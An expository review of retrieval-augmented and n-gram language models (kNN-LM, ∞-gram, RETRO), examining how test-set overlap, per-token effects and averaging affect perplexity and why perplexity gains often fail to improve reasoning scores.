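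Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, built a separate datastore for each kind of text. Their 1.3-billion-parameter network had trained only on public-domain and permissively licensed material, mostly code and legal documents. Across eight kinds of text that were largely outside its training data, the datastores lowered its average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. Placing a retrieved passage in the model's input, and leaving the model to use it, lowered the average only to 16.9. With the datastores, perplexity fell from 19.0 to 6.6 on clinical notes and from 13.2 to 5.9 on company emails, but only from 19.3 to 17.4 on books. Notes and emails probably repeat standard wording far more than books do.

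### A small model with counts against a large one without

The ∞-gram produced large gains on stronger models. Liu and colleagues mixed it with several families of networks and measured perplexity on the Pile's test set:

| Network | Alone | With counts from the Pile | With counts from the Pile and RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.6B | 14.61 | 9.93 | |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 8.61 | 7.36 | |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.83 | 5.06 | 4.66 |
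| Llama-2 13B | 5.43 | 4.76 | 4.42 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

(The Llama-2 models use a different tokenizer from the other two, so their perplexities are not comparable with those above them.)

Adding counts to Llama-2 70B lowered its perplexity from 4.65 to 3.95, a reduction of 0.16 nats per token. Liu and colleagues call this a 19 percent improvement because they measure how much of the gap between the original perplexity and a perfect score of 1 was closed. Measured against the original perplexity alone, the reduction is 15 percent.

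With counts, Llama-2 13B reached a perplexity of 4.42, beating the 70B model without them, and the 7B model came within 0.01 of the 70B model. Adding a lookup in 1.8 trillion tokens of text therefore lowered the 13B model's perplexity at least as much as making the network five times larger. Liu and colleagues did not give the models a reasoning test, so there is no evidence that the 13B model with counts could solve problems as well as the 70B model.

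The kinds of tokens the ∞-gram predicted well make that doubtful. Liu and colleagues observed that it was good at completing common phrases, names and words made of several tokens. After "educated at Tr", for example, it could supply the rest of "Trinity College". It was poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name, which is usually the token that requires knowing who or what the sentence is about. However, an appendix mentions evidence that the ∞-gram can greatly outperform Llama-2 70B on a test of factual recall, though it gives no figures.

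The ∞-gram also helped most on the tokens that Llama-2 predicted worst. It correctly predicted more than 20 percent of the tokens to which Llama-2 had given very low probabilities, and about half of those for which the corpus contained only one continuation.

Some of the gain came from the text in the corpus rather than from counting itself. GPT-Neo had already trained on the Pile, so the counts added no new text, and they closed 16 percent of the gap between its perplexity and a perfect score. They closed 34 percent of the gap for the 1.6B version of GPT-2, which had trained on other web text. Counts from only the part of the Pile that matched the test text worked about as well as counts from all of it.

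### Is the gain pure lookup?

A kNN-LM improves a network by searching the text the network was trained on. To test whether the gain comes from recovering details the network did not retain, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second network until it had memorised the whole training set. Mixing it with the original network lowered validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore, so memorisation alone evidently does not explain the gain. They concluded that the datastore works because the original network is good at identifying similar contexts, an ability the memorising network had partly lost.

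In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) removed the datastore from the kNN-LM. The kNN-LM searches its datastore using activations from slightly earlier in the network than those that produce its ordinary predictions. Xu and colleagues trained a second output layer on those earlier activations and mixed its predictions with the original ones. This lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.10 for the kNN-LM. They calculated that this achieved about 55 percent of the kNN-LM's improvement without any retrieval.

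Two of their other results are harder to explain by lookup alone. An approximate search for neighbours gave a better perplexity than an exact one, 19.17 against 19.74, perhaps because the imprecision kept the system from relying too heavily on particular training sentences. Mixing in a second network, identical except for its random starting point, gave a perplexity of 18.94, slightly better than adding the datastore. Part of the datastore's benefit may therefore come from averaging two different predictions. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a datastore still improved mixtures of several networks.

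In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced the datastore with a small network trained to predict the stored tokens from the stored activations. This lowered perplexity from 20.13 to 18.68, while retrieval lowered it to 16.92. The network kept a little under half of the gain from retrieval with less than 4 percent of the storage.

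Chiang and colleagues also invented a village of 500 people and trained GPT-2 on sentences that named a villager, added an irrelevant detail and then named the villager's child. The test sentences left out the detail. GPT-2 did much worse than a perfect learner would, and adding a datastore helped, although none of the test sentences appeared in it word for word. The small network helped even more. They conceded that it was still not fully clear why kNN-LMs work.

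Whatever the cause, better networks gain less. Xu and colleagues added a datastore to GPT-2 models of different sizes and tested them on WikiText-103:

| Network | Parameters | Alone | With datastore | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 18.25 | 14.84 | 19% |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 14.84 | 12.55 | 15% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 11.55 | 10.37 | 10% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.56 | 9.76 | 8% |

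A larger network seems to learn some of what the datastore would otherwise supply. The largest network in the table is tiny by current standards, so the table is weak evidence of how much a frontier model would gain. The ∞-gram results suggest that a sufficiently large corpus can still help a much bigger network, though there too Llama-2 70B gained less than the 7B model.

### Overlap with the test text

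Lookup works best when the stored text contains the test text or a near copy of it. In another example from Khandelwal and colleagues, a test passage about Anzac Day says that thousands of people gather each year at memorials "to", and the next word is "honour". A different Wikipedia article in the training set contains almost the same two sentences. The network gave "honour" a probability of 0.025, and the datastore gave it 0.995. Khandelwal and colleagues kept whole articles out of the training data for testing, but that doesn't exclude paragraphs that editors copied from one article to another.

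Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, measured how much this matters. They searched the datastore for every sequence of eight or more words that also occurred in the test text, and deleted it along with a 200-token window around it. They did this for WikiText-103 and for PG-19, a collection of old books:

| Test text | Network alone | Full datastore | Overlaps deleted | Share of gain left |
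|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 | 24% |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 | 85% |

On Wikipedia text, deleting passages that shared long strings with the test set removed three quarters of the gain. This figure may overstate the role of copying, since the deletions also removed relevant text around each match. On books, most of the gain remained after the deletions. The neighbours there tended to share a short phrase, a sentence structure or a theme with the test passage. For example, one useful neighbour for a passage by Thoreau about floating down a "historic stream" described boats making their way up a "majestic stream".

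Liu and colleagues took more care than Khandelwal and colleagues to keep test documents out of the corpus, because an ∞-gram could otherwise copy an entire test document. They broke each training document into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens and discarded the document if at least 80 percent of those sequences also appeared in the test or validation data. This removed 0.6 percent of the Pile's training documents and 0.08 percent of RedPajama's.

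The rule catches duplicates of whole documents but misses much shared text. If a 1,500-token web page includes a full 500-token test article, only about a third of the page's sequences match, so the page stays in the corpus. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to say what counts as contamination, since an identical sentence may be the kind of quotation a model would also encounter in normal use.

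To answer doubts about the filter, they also tested Llama-2 13B on Wikipedia articles written between April and August 2023, after the corpus was complete. By the same measure as before, the counts closed between 0 and 6 percent of the distance to a perfect score on these articles, depending on the month, compared with 23 percent on the Pile's test set. The range rose to 3 to 20 percent when a separate model set the interpolation weight for each token from the length and frequency of the match, though the baselines were somewhat different. Leftover overlap may explain only part of the difference between the Pile and the new articles, because the Pile's test set covers more than Wikipedia. Still, with fixed weights, most of the advantage disappeared on text that the corpus could not have contained.

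## Which tokens do the gains come from?

A lookup component can lower perplexity while making most predictions worse, as in the previous section's four-token example. Whether this happens in real text depends on which tokens gain, and by how much.

### A few large gains and many small losses

With p₀ and q again standing for the probabilities that the network and the lookup component gave to the actual token, mixing lowers the token's loss by

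$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\lambda q + (1-\lambda)\,p_0}{p_0} = \ln\left(1-\lambda+\lambda\,\frac{q}{p_0}\right)$$

The prediction improves if q is greater than p₀ and gets worse if q is smaller. The loss can rise by no more than −ln(1−λ), as the previous section explained, but the reduction grows with the ratio of q to p₀, so it is largest where the network gave the actual token a very low probability. At a λ of 0.25, some typical cases look like this:

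| Network alone | Lookup | Mixture | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.675 | +0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.875 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.600 | −0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.226 | −5.42 |

The gain in the last row makes up for 18 tokens with the worst possible increase.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found a milder version of this pattern in real text. They used GPT-2 small fine-tuned on WikiText-103, with a datastore made from the same training text and a λ of 0.25. The datastore lowered validation perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. But in examples sampled from the validation and test sets, it improved the prediction of 42 percent of the tokens and worsened the other 58 percent. It worsened most predictions for every part of speech, and more than 60 percent of those for verbs, pronouns and adjectives.

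This count treats a slight worsening the same as a serious one. If the network gives a token a probability of 0.95 and the datastore gives it 0.9, the prediction counts as worse, but the loss rises by only about 0.01 nats. Overall, perplexity fell by the equivalent of 0.16 nats per token. If the sampled passages were typical, the loss on the improved tokens must have fallen by between 0.38 and 0.78 nats on average, depending on how much it rose on the others.

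Wang and colleagues suspect that the many small losses are one reason why the kNN-LM's generated text was no better than that of GPT-2 alone. They tested only Wikipedia text. Their datastore had about 100 million entries, and a larger one might help more tokens.

### Reading retrieved text

A kNN-LM with a fixed λ gives the datastore the same weight on every token, even when the search finds nothing relevant. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) presented RETRO, a design that has no such weight. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar chunks by comparing numerical summaries computed by a separate network, BERT. It retrieves each match and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document.

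The language model accesses these passages as it predicts the next chunk through attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on other parts of its input and learn which are useful. Because the model trains with retrieved passages, it can learn to copy them, combine them with what it has already learned, or ignore them.

On the WikiText-103 test set, the network had a perplexity of 22.96 without retrieval. Retrieving from a database of 4 billion Wikipedia tokens lowered this to 18.97, and using a database of 1.8 trillion tokens from many sources lowered it to 3.92. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the last figure partly to their duplicate filter missing some overlap with the test articles.

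To see how much overlap mattered, the RETRO team measured the longest string each test chunk shared with its nearest neighbours in the training data. RETRO still outperformed an ordinary network on chunks that shared fewer than 8 consecutive tokens. It also did better on Wikipedia articles that people had added or heavily edited months after the team collected its data. The team concluded that RETRO could both copy retrieved text and generalise from it. But RETRO did not improve predictions on a collection of mathematics problems, perhaps because the retrieved passages were no help.

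### Sorting tokens by overlap

A chunk without a long shared string may still contain many short ones, so Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues examined individual tokens in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023). They built their own version of RETRO, based on the original's 425-million-parameter network, and measured each token's overlap, which is the number of consecutive tokens, ending with that one, that also occur together in a retrieved passage.

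Suppose the text reads "it rises in the Black Forest" and a retrieved passage contains "a village in the Black Forest". If each word is a token, "rises" has an overlap of 0, "in" has 1, "the" has 2, "Black" has 3 and "Forest" has 4.

Retrieval lowered the loss by 11 percent overall, by 42 percent on computer code, and by 3 percent on Wikipedia. Nearly all of the improvement came from tokens with some overlap. When the overlap was at least three tokens, retrieval almost never made a prediction worse. For tokens with no overlap, it improved some predictions and worsened others, and was slightly harmful on net.

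With retrieval on, the average loss at an overlap of five tokens was 6 percent of the loss on tokens with no overlap. That figure alone would exaggerate the effect of retrieval, because the fifth word of a phrase that also occurs elsewhere is often easy to guess even without retrieval. Comparing each token's loss with and without retrieval avoids this problem.

The result doesn't prove that RETRO can only continue copied strings. A token counts as overlapping if it occurs anywhere in the retrieved text, even in a passage that states the relevant fact in different words. Retrieval helped even at an overlap of 1, where the preceding word differs in the retrieved passage, so the network couldn't have just been continuing a phrase. But it may have done something almost as crude, such as raising the probability of every word in the passage.

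The replication was also small, with a dataset of 52 billion tokens, about 2.5 percent of the original's. Norlund and colleagues did not have the resources to train a separate network without retrieval, so for that comparison they removed the retrieval layers from the same network.

### Shared words or similar meaning

*Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023) tested whether RETRO's gains depended more on shared words or on similar meaning. For each chunk, they calculated how much retrieval lowered perplexity. This reduction had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of tokens the chunk shared with the retrieved text, and 0.33 with their similarity of meaning, as measured by a network that summarises sentences.

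They then replaced search by meaning with BM25, without retraining the language model. BM25, a method from the 1990s, scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

| Search method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.00 |
| Similar meaning | 10.87 |
| Similar meaning, then re-ranked by shared words | 10.46 |
| Shared words | 8.95 |

Searching by shared words lowered perplexity by a further 18 percent compared with searching by meaning. Anyone choosing between the methods by perplexity would pick word matching. Doostmohammadi and colleagues did not test whether word matching was also better for answering questions or any other task.

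Shared words also affect whether a network learns to use retrieval. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added retrieval to an existing network with 345 million parameters. They trained several versions, each with a different limit on how many tokens a chunk could share with a retrieved passage, and tested them all without a limit.

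Raising the limit made little difference up to 32 tokens, half the length of a chunk. Perplexity eventually fell to about 5.6 with limits of 38 or more, but never fell below about 10 with lower limits. The networks apparently learned to use the retrieved text only if it often contained many of the same words.

In this case, lower perplexity went with better answers. The versions that had learned to use retrieval also scored higher on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the researchers supplied with relevant passages. In a variation, they replaced part of the retrieved text with a paraphrase of the chunk. Versions that used retrieval then gave about 11 percent of answers exactly right, compared with about 5 percent for one that did not. The paraphrases cut the training needed by about 40 percent and raised the best perplexity from 5.6 to 6.1, but the question scores stayed about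 the same. Copying helps with such questions because the answer is often in the passages. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann tested only one size of network, and did not test problems that require working out an answer.

### Recall within a text

A small group of tokens can also account for most of the difference in perplexity between two networks that have no datastore. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared networks that use attention with networks that use gated convolutions, both trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. Gated convolutions need less compute on long texts, but they combine tokens using filters that don't change with the text.

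They then singled out tokens that a network would probably have to recall from earlier in the same text. If an article mentions "Tim Rice" and later repeats the name, the second "Rice" may be such a token. The rule was that the pair of tokens had to have occurred earlier in the text, but no more than 1,250 times in the training data, so that the network was unlikely to have memorised it. These are the perplexities for networks with about 360 million parameters:

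| Network | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV's overall perplexity is only 4 percent higher than the attention network's, but it is nearly twice as high on recall tokens and slightly lower on the others. Arora and colleagues calculated that recall tokens accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between the two kinds of network, though these tokens made up only 6.4 percent of the Pile. On recall tokens, an attention network with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena network with 1.4 billion.

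A gain concentrated in a few tokens can therefore reflect a useful ability, in this case picking up a new name or term and using it later. The difference in that ability looks small in the overall average. The rule detects only exact repeats, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether a network can recall a fact when the wording changes.

### Tokens that depend on distant text

Averaging causes a similar problem for long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models built for long inputs and found that their perplexities did not match their performance on most long-text tasks. Llama-2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to theirs.

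In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because a model can predict most tokens from nearby text alone. They first tested the idea on LongEval, in which a model must find one line in a long list and report the number it contains. Most of the expected answer repeats wording from the question, and only the number depends on the list. For the two models they examined, perplexity on the number was closely related to accuracy as the length of the list varied, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to accuracy.

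Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to find the tokens that depend on distant text. It predicted each token once from the full preceding text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. They kept the tokens that met two conditions:

$$\ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{\text{short}} > 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \ln p_{\text{full}} > -2$$

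A token was kept only if the full text made it more than 7.4 times as probable and gave it a probability above 0.135. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens alone.

They calculated both measures on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared them with scores on three sets of long-text tasks. If lower perplexity goes with higher scores, the correlation should be close to −1.

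| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Selecting the tokens with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1 8B, worked about as well. Other thresholds gave correlations between −0.69 and −0.97. But when each model selected its own tokens, LongPPL could no longer distinguish good models from bad ones.

A training experiment provides some evidence that predicting the selected tokens better causes higher scores, which these correlations alone don't prove. Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on books, giving more weight to tokens that benefited from distant text. After 200 steps it scored 46 percent on LongEval, compared with 24 percent for the same model trained with the ordinary loss. The improvement on LongBench was much smaller, from 26.9 to 28.2, and with academic papers as training data, the LongEval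 score rose only from 14 to 16 percent.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, found that LongPPL fell predictably as they trained models on more long text. In their longest run, with a model of 1.22 billion parameters, RULER scores also improved.

LongPPL is only suitable for texts with enough tokens that depend on distant context. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than 10 such tokens because their results were often unstable. Ordinary perplexity worked better for short chains of written reasoning in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with about 0.6 for LongPPL.

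*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the length of the context usually improved predictions for more than 40 percent of tokens, and for more tokens than it made worse. Most of these gains were probably small. In the government reports that Fang and colleagues used, fewer than 10 percent of tokens gained more than 2 nats from the full text.

### A wrong answer with a near-perfect score

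In an extreme case, averaging can hide a mistake almost completely. Veličković and colleagues proved this for copying a string of zeros and ones, using an earlier theorem about Transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models. The theorem implies that changing a tiny share of the tokens in a long enough input barely changes the model's predictions.

Suppose a model can confidently copy a row of zeros of any length. If one digit in a very long row is changed to a 1, the predictions stay almost the same, so the model writes a row of zeros and gets the copy wrong. But its loss is high on only one of the N digits. If it gives each of the other digits a probability of 1−γ and the changed digit a probability of ε, the log-perplexity is

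$$L = \frac{-(N-1)\ln(1-\gamma) - \ln \varepsilon}{N}$$

Suppose a model copying a string of 1,000 digits gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9999 at every position except one, where the digit has been changed and the model gives it 0.0001. The log-perplexity is 0.009 nats, or a perplexity of 1.009, where 1 is perfect, even though the copy is wrong.

The proof applies to Transformers that use common position encodings and always choose the most probable token. It also assumes that, at every length, the model can copy some string correctly, and that no probability is exactly zero. Log-perplexity approaches zero only if the model is completely certain of the string it can copy. If it gives each digit a probability of 0.99, the guaranteed limit is about 0.01 nats. The proof shows that such failures exist but doesn't show that they are common.

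Veličković and colleagues also observed the effect in a small Transformer and in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They compared rows of zeros with rows that ended in a single 1. As the rows got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the log-perplexities of the two rows converged. The researchers note that a measure such as LongPPL might avoid this problem, since it averages over far fewer tokens. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

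Confident mistakes can also give a more accurate model a worse perplexity, as in the first section's example. To see how often this happens, the team trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, lower log-perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

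## Do the gains carry over to reasoning and instruction following?

Geng and colleagues tested whether a datastore that improves a model's predictions of encyclopedia articles or mathematics textbooks also helps it answer questions on the same subjects. They added datastores to three open-weight models, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Perplexity fell on text that resembled the datastore, and scores on simple classification tasks tended to rise a little, but most reasoning scores fell a little.

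### Twenty tasks and two datastores

Geng and colleagues built two datastores for each model. The first, which they called Wiki, held 610 million tokens, of which 73 percent came from news articles, only 23 percent from Wikipedia, and the rest from product and film reviews. The second held 200 million tokens from 3,940 mathematics textbooks, including both theorems and practice questions.

For each model and datastore, they tried interpolation weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then ran every task with the settings that gave the lowest perplexity on similar text. The best weight was 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for the other two models.

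The first version of the paper counts 22 datasets, apparently including the two texts used to measure perplexity. The other 20 are tasks. In nine of them the model classifies a text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Geng and colleagues expected pattern matching to be enough for these. The remaining eleven test factual knowledge, school science, common sense and arithmetic. With the Wiki datastore, the three models scored as follows:

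| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 10.63 | 39.22 | 14.83 |
| with datastore | 9.74 | 38.68 | 12.05 |
| Llama-3 8B | 9.70 | 42.67 | 45.72 |
| with datastore | 9.32 | 42.32 | 44.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.72 | 41.91 | 36.30 |
| with datastore | 9.29 | 41.80 | 36.45 |

These perplexities are per word, so they can be compared between models with different tokenizers. With the datastore, Llama-2 predicted Wikipedia almost as well as Llama-3 did alone, but it solved only 12 percent of the arithmetic problems, compared with 46 percent for Llama-3.

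With a datastore of mathematics textbooks, Llama-2 scored 13.48 percent on GSM8K, which was better than with the Wiki datastore but worse than with no datastore. The Wiki datastore also did not help Llama-2 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, even though both are based on Wikipedia. Its Wikipedia text comes from WikiText-103, which covers only a small part of Wikipedia, so many of the answers may have been missing.

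Some scores did improve. With the Wiki datastore, Llama-2 did better on seven of the nine classification tasks, with accuracy on customer reviews rising from 74.55 to 76.95 percent. Its score on BBH, a collection of difficult puzzles that includes counting and logic problems, also rose from 30.69 to 32.08 percent, though the other two models' scores fell.

Several of the classification gains are tiny. On CB, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-2 improved from 50.00 to 51.79 percent. All the CB scores are multiples of 1/56, so the test set evidently had 56 examples, and the improvement is one more correct answer. On two sets of film reviews, Llama-2's scores with the Wiki datastore fell slightly in the first version of the paper but rose slightly in the published version.

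### How large is the sampling error?

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If two versions of a model answer shares p₁ and p₂ of n questions correctly, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) lists, and the usual MMLU test set has about 14,000 questions. For Llama-2 with the Wiki datastore, this gives:

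| Test | Change in score (points) | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.54 | 0.58 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | −2.78 | 1.33 | −2.1 |

The MMLU result shows neither a gain nor harm, because the 95 percent interval for the change runs from −1.7 to +0.6 points. That interval also makes a large gain unlikely. The GSM8K drop, about 37 fewer correct answers, is better evidence of harm. But it is one of the largest changes among many comparisons, and a few changes of two standard errors are likely by chance. On the same test, Llama-3's score fell by 0.7 standard errors and Mistral's hardly changed.

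The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both versions answered the same questions, so it probably overstates the standard error. If 100 GSM8K answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error would be 0.76 points and the drop would be 3.7 standard errors. Geng and colleagues don't report how many answers changed.

The overall pattern is more convincing than any single score. Geng and colleagues tested three models on eleven reasoning tasks, which gives 33 comparisons for each datastore. With the Wiki datastore, scores fell in 27 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one, with an average change of −0.56 points. With the mathematics datastore, they fell in 29 and rose in four. The reported p-values for the two sets are 0.0007 and 0.000001. These match a test that treats the 33 comparisons as independent. That overstates the certainty, because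 the three models answered the same questions with help from the same stored text. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general improvement in reasoning.

For classification, the p-value was 0.036 with the Wiki datastore and 0.661 with the mathematics datastore, so only the Wiki result is evidence of a gain, and that evidence is modest at best.

The drop in perplexity also depended partly on overlap between the test documents and the datastore. When Geng and colleagues removed test documents that shared an eight-gram with the datastore, Llama-2's reduction on Wikipedia text shrank from 8.4 to 1.3 percent, and Mistral's perplexity rose slightly, from 12.58 to 12.72. On mathematics textbooks, most of Llama-2's reduction remained.

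Geng and colleagues say their computing budget limited them to datastores of up to 610 million tokens and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They think it unlikely, though not impossible, that a larger datastore of general web text would improve reasoning. The largest corpus in the ∞-gram perplexity tests had 1.8 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many as their largest datastore.

### How a lookup can spoil an answer

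In one of their examples, the model has to name the two rivers that meet in the town where Copsi, an 11th-century earl of Northumbria, went to live. This takes two steps, because one passage says that Copsi went to York and another says that York stands where the Ouse meets the Foss.

The search found both passages. It also found an article about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, in which the words "Two Rivers Press was" come before "founded". The probabilities of the two candidate words were:

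| Next word | Network | Datastore | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouse | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| founded | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The datastore made the correct word, "Ouse", more probable, which lowered its loss by 0.41 nats. But it raised the probability of a wrong word, "founded", even more, so "founded" became more probable than "Ouse". Perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it improved even though the answer got worse.

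In other cases the search matches only part of the question. A HotpotQA question asks which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared as a guest in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The retrieved contexts were all about *Stargate SG-1*, and the tokens that followed them were "Christopher", "Jack" and "Michael". The lookup has no step that checks whether a candidate also meets the second condition. The model correctly answered Don S. Davis without the datastore, but with it answered Michael Shanks, another member of the *Stargate* cast.

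Common names cause similar mistakes. When asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, the model with the datastore answered "Terry Gilliam", because "Gilliam" often followed "Terry" in the stored text. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) reports that a kNN-LM predicts low-frequency tokens worse than its network does alone, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that such tokens would benefit. The paper compares average probabilities, which don't always track perplexity, but its result is relevant because the answer to a factual question is often a rare name.

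### One arithmetic problem

A BBH problem asks how many musical instruments someone has, given three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The answer is 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 11, and the model got it right on its own. At the point where the answer should appear, the search looks for contexts in which a number is likely to follow. Three of the contexts it found were:

| Stored context | Next token |
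|---|---|
| the total completion time of a route through four points | 10 |
| the length of the strings in a question about passwords | 10 |
| the total completion time of another route | 14 |

All three numbers come from other problems. The stored text correctly indicates that a number comes next, but the numbers in it are unrelated to the trumpets. The model with the datastore answered 10.

Suppose the network gave "11" a probability of 0.40 and "10" a probability of 0.35, and the three neighbours had equal weight. The datastore would then give "10" a probability of 0.67, "14" a probability of 0.33 and "11" zero. At a λ of 0.2, the mixture gives

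$$p(11) = 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.32, \qquad p(10) = 0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.67 = 0.41$$

The answer changes from 11 to 10. If the network had been more certain, with 0.80 for "11" and 0.10 for "10", the mixture would have given them 0.64 and 0.21, and the answer would have stayed correct. So a datastore is most likely to cause mistakes on problems the network can only just solve.

Longer solutions give the datastore more chances to introduce an error. A model that writes out the sum might go from 3 + 3 = 6 to 6 + 1 = 7 to 7 + 4 = 11. If the datastore changes the 7 to an 8, every later step can be correct and the answer will still be 12. If it changed one number in 100 and a solution depended on ten numbers, about 10 percent of otherwise correct solutions would fail. This may be one reason Llama-2 lost more on GSM8K, where it writes out its working, than on MMLU.

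### When mixing leaves the choice unchanged

On a multiple-choice question with one-token options, such as the letters A to D, a datastore can change the probabilities without changing the answer. Let A be the network's first choice and B any other option. After mixing, the gap between them is

$$p(A) - p(B) = (1-\lambda)\,[p_0(A) - p_0(B)] + \lambda\,[q(A) - q(B)]$$

If the component gives both options the same probability, the last term is zero. The gap shrinks to 1−λ times its size but stays positive, so A still has the higher probability. This holds whether the component gives every letter 0.25 or gives every letter zero because its neighbours contain none of them.

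B overtakes A only if

$$q(B) - q(A) > \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,[p_0(A) - p_0(B)]$$

At a λ of 0.2, q(B) − q(A) has to be more than four times the network's margin for A over B, and at 0.1 it has to be more than nine times that margin. Since q(B) − q(A) can't exceed 1, no datastore can overturn a margin of more than λ/(1−λ), which is 0.25 when λ is 0.2 and 0.11 when λ is 0.1.

The loss can still change substantially. Suppose the network gives option B a probability of 0.031, option C, the correct one, 0.028, and most of the rest to non-letter tokens. Mixing in a component that gives each of the four letters 0.25, with λ = 0.2, raises these probabilities to 0.075 and 0.072. The loss on the correct letter falls by 0.95 nats, but the model still chooses B.

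The rule doesn't hold for every scoring method. If an option consists of several tokens, the evaluator multiplies their probabilities, so adding the same amount to each helps most when one token was very improbable. Geng and colleagues also corrected for how common an option's wording is, by dividing its probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt. Suppose these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10 for option A, and 0.06 and 0.02 for option B. The ratios are 2 for A and 3 for B, so B wins. If a component with a weight λ of 0.2 is mixed in and assigns a probability of 0.25 in all four cases, the ratios become 1.62 for A and 1.48 for B, so A wins. The derivation explains how a datastore can leave a multiple-choice score unchanged, but it doesn't fully account for the scores in this study.

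### Putting the answer in the datastore

Perhaps the datastores failed only because they lacked the right passages. To check, Geng and colleagues built new ones from the training and test examples of three question sets, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. The scores without a datastore match those of Llama-3:

| Question set | Perplexity alone | With answer stored | Score alone | With answer stored |
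|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |

On Natural Questions, perplexity fell by 92 percent, but the score only doubled, to less than half of the maximum. The score for Natural Questions and HotpotQA gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Geng and colleagues conclude that poor retrieval can't fully explain the failures, although better retrieval would clearly help.

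The interpolation weight may explain much of the result. Geng and colleagues don't report the weight for this test, but they used 0.1 for Llama-3 elsewhere. If the datastore put all its probability on the correct token, the mixture would give that token a probability of at least 0.1, so perplexity would be at most 10. All three perplexities are just below 10. But by the condition above, the mixture would still choose the network's top token whenever the network gave it over 0.11 more probability than the correct one.

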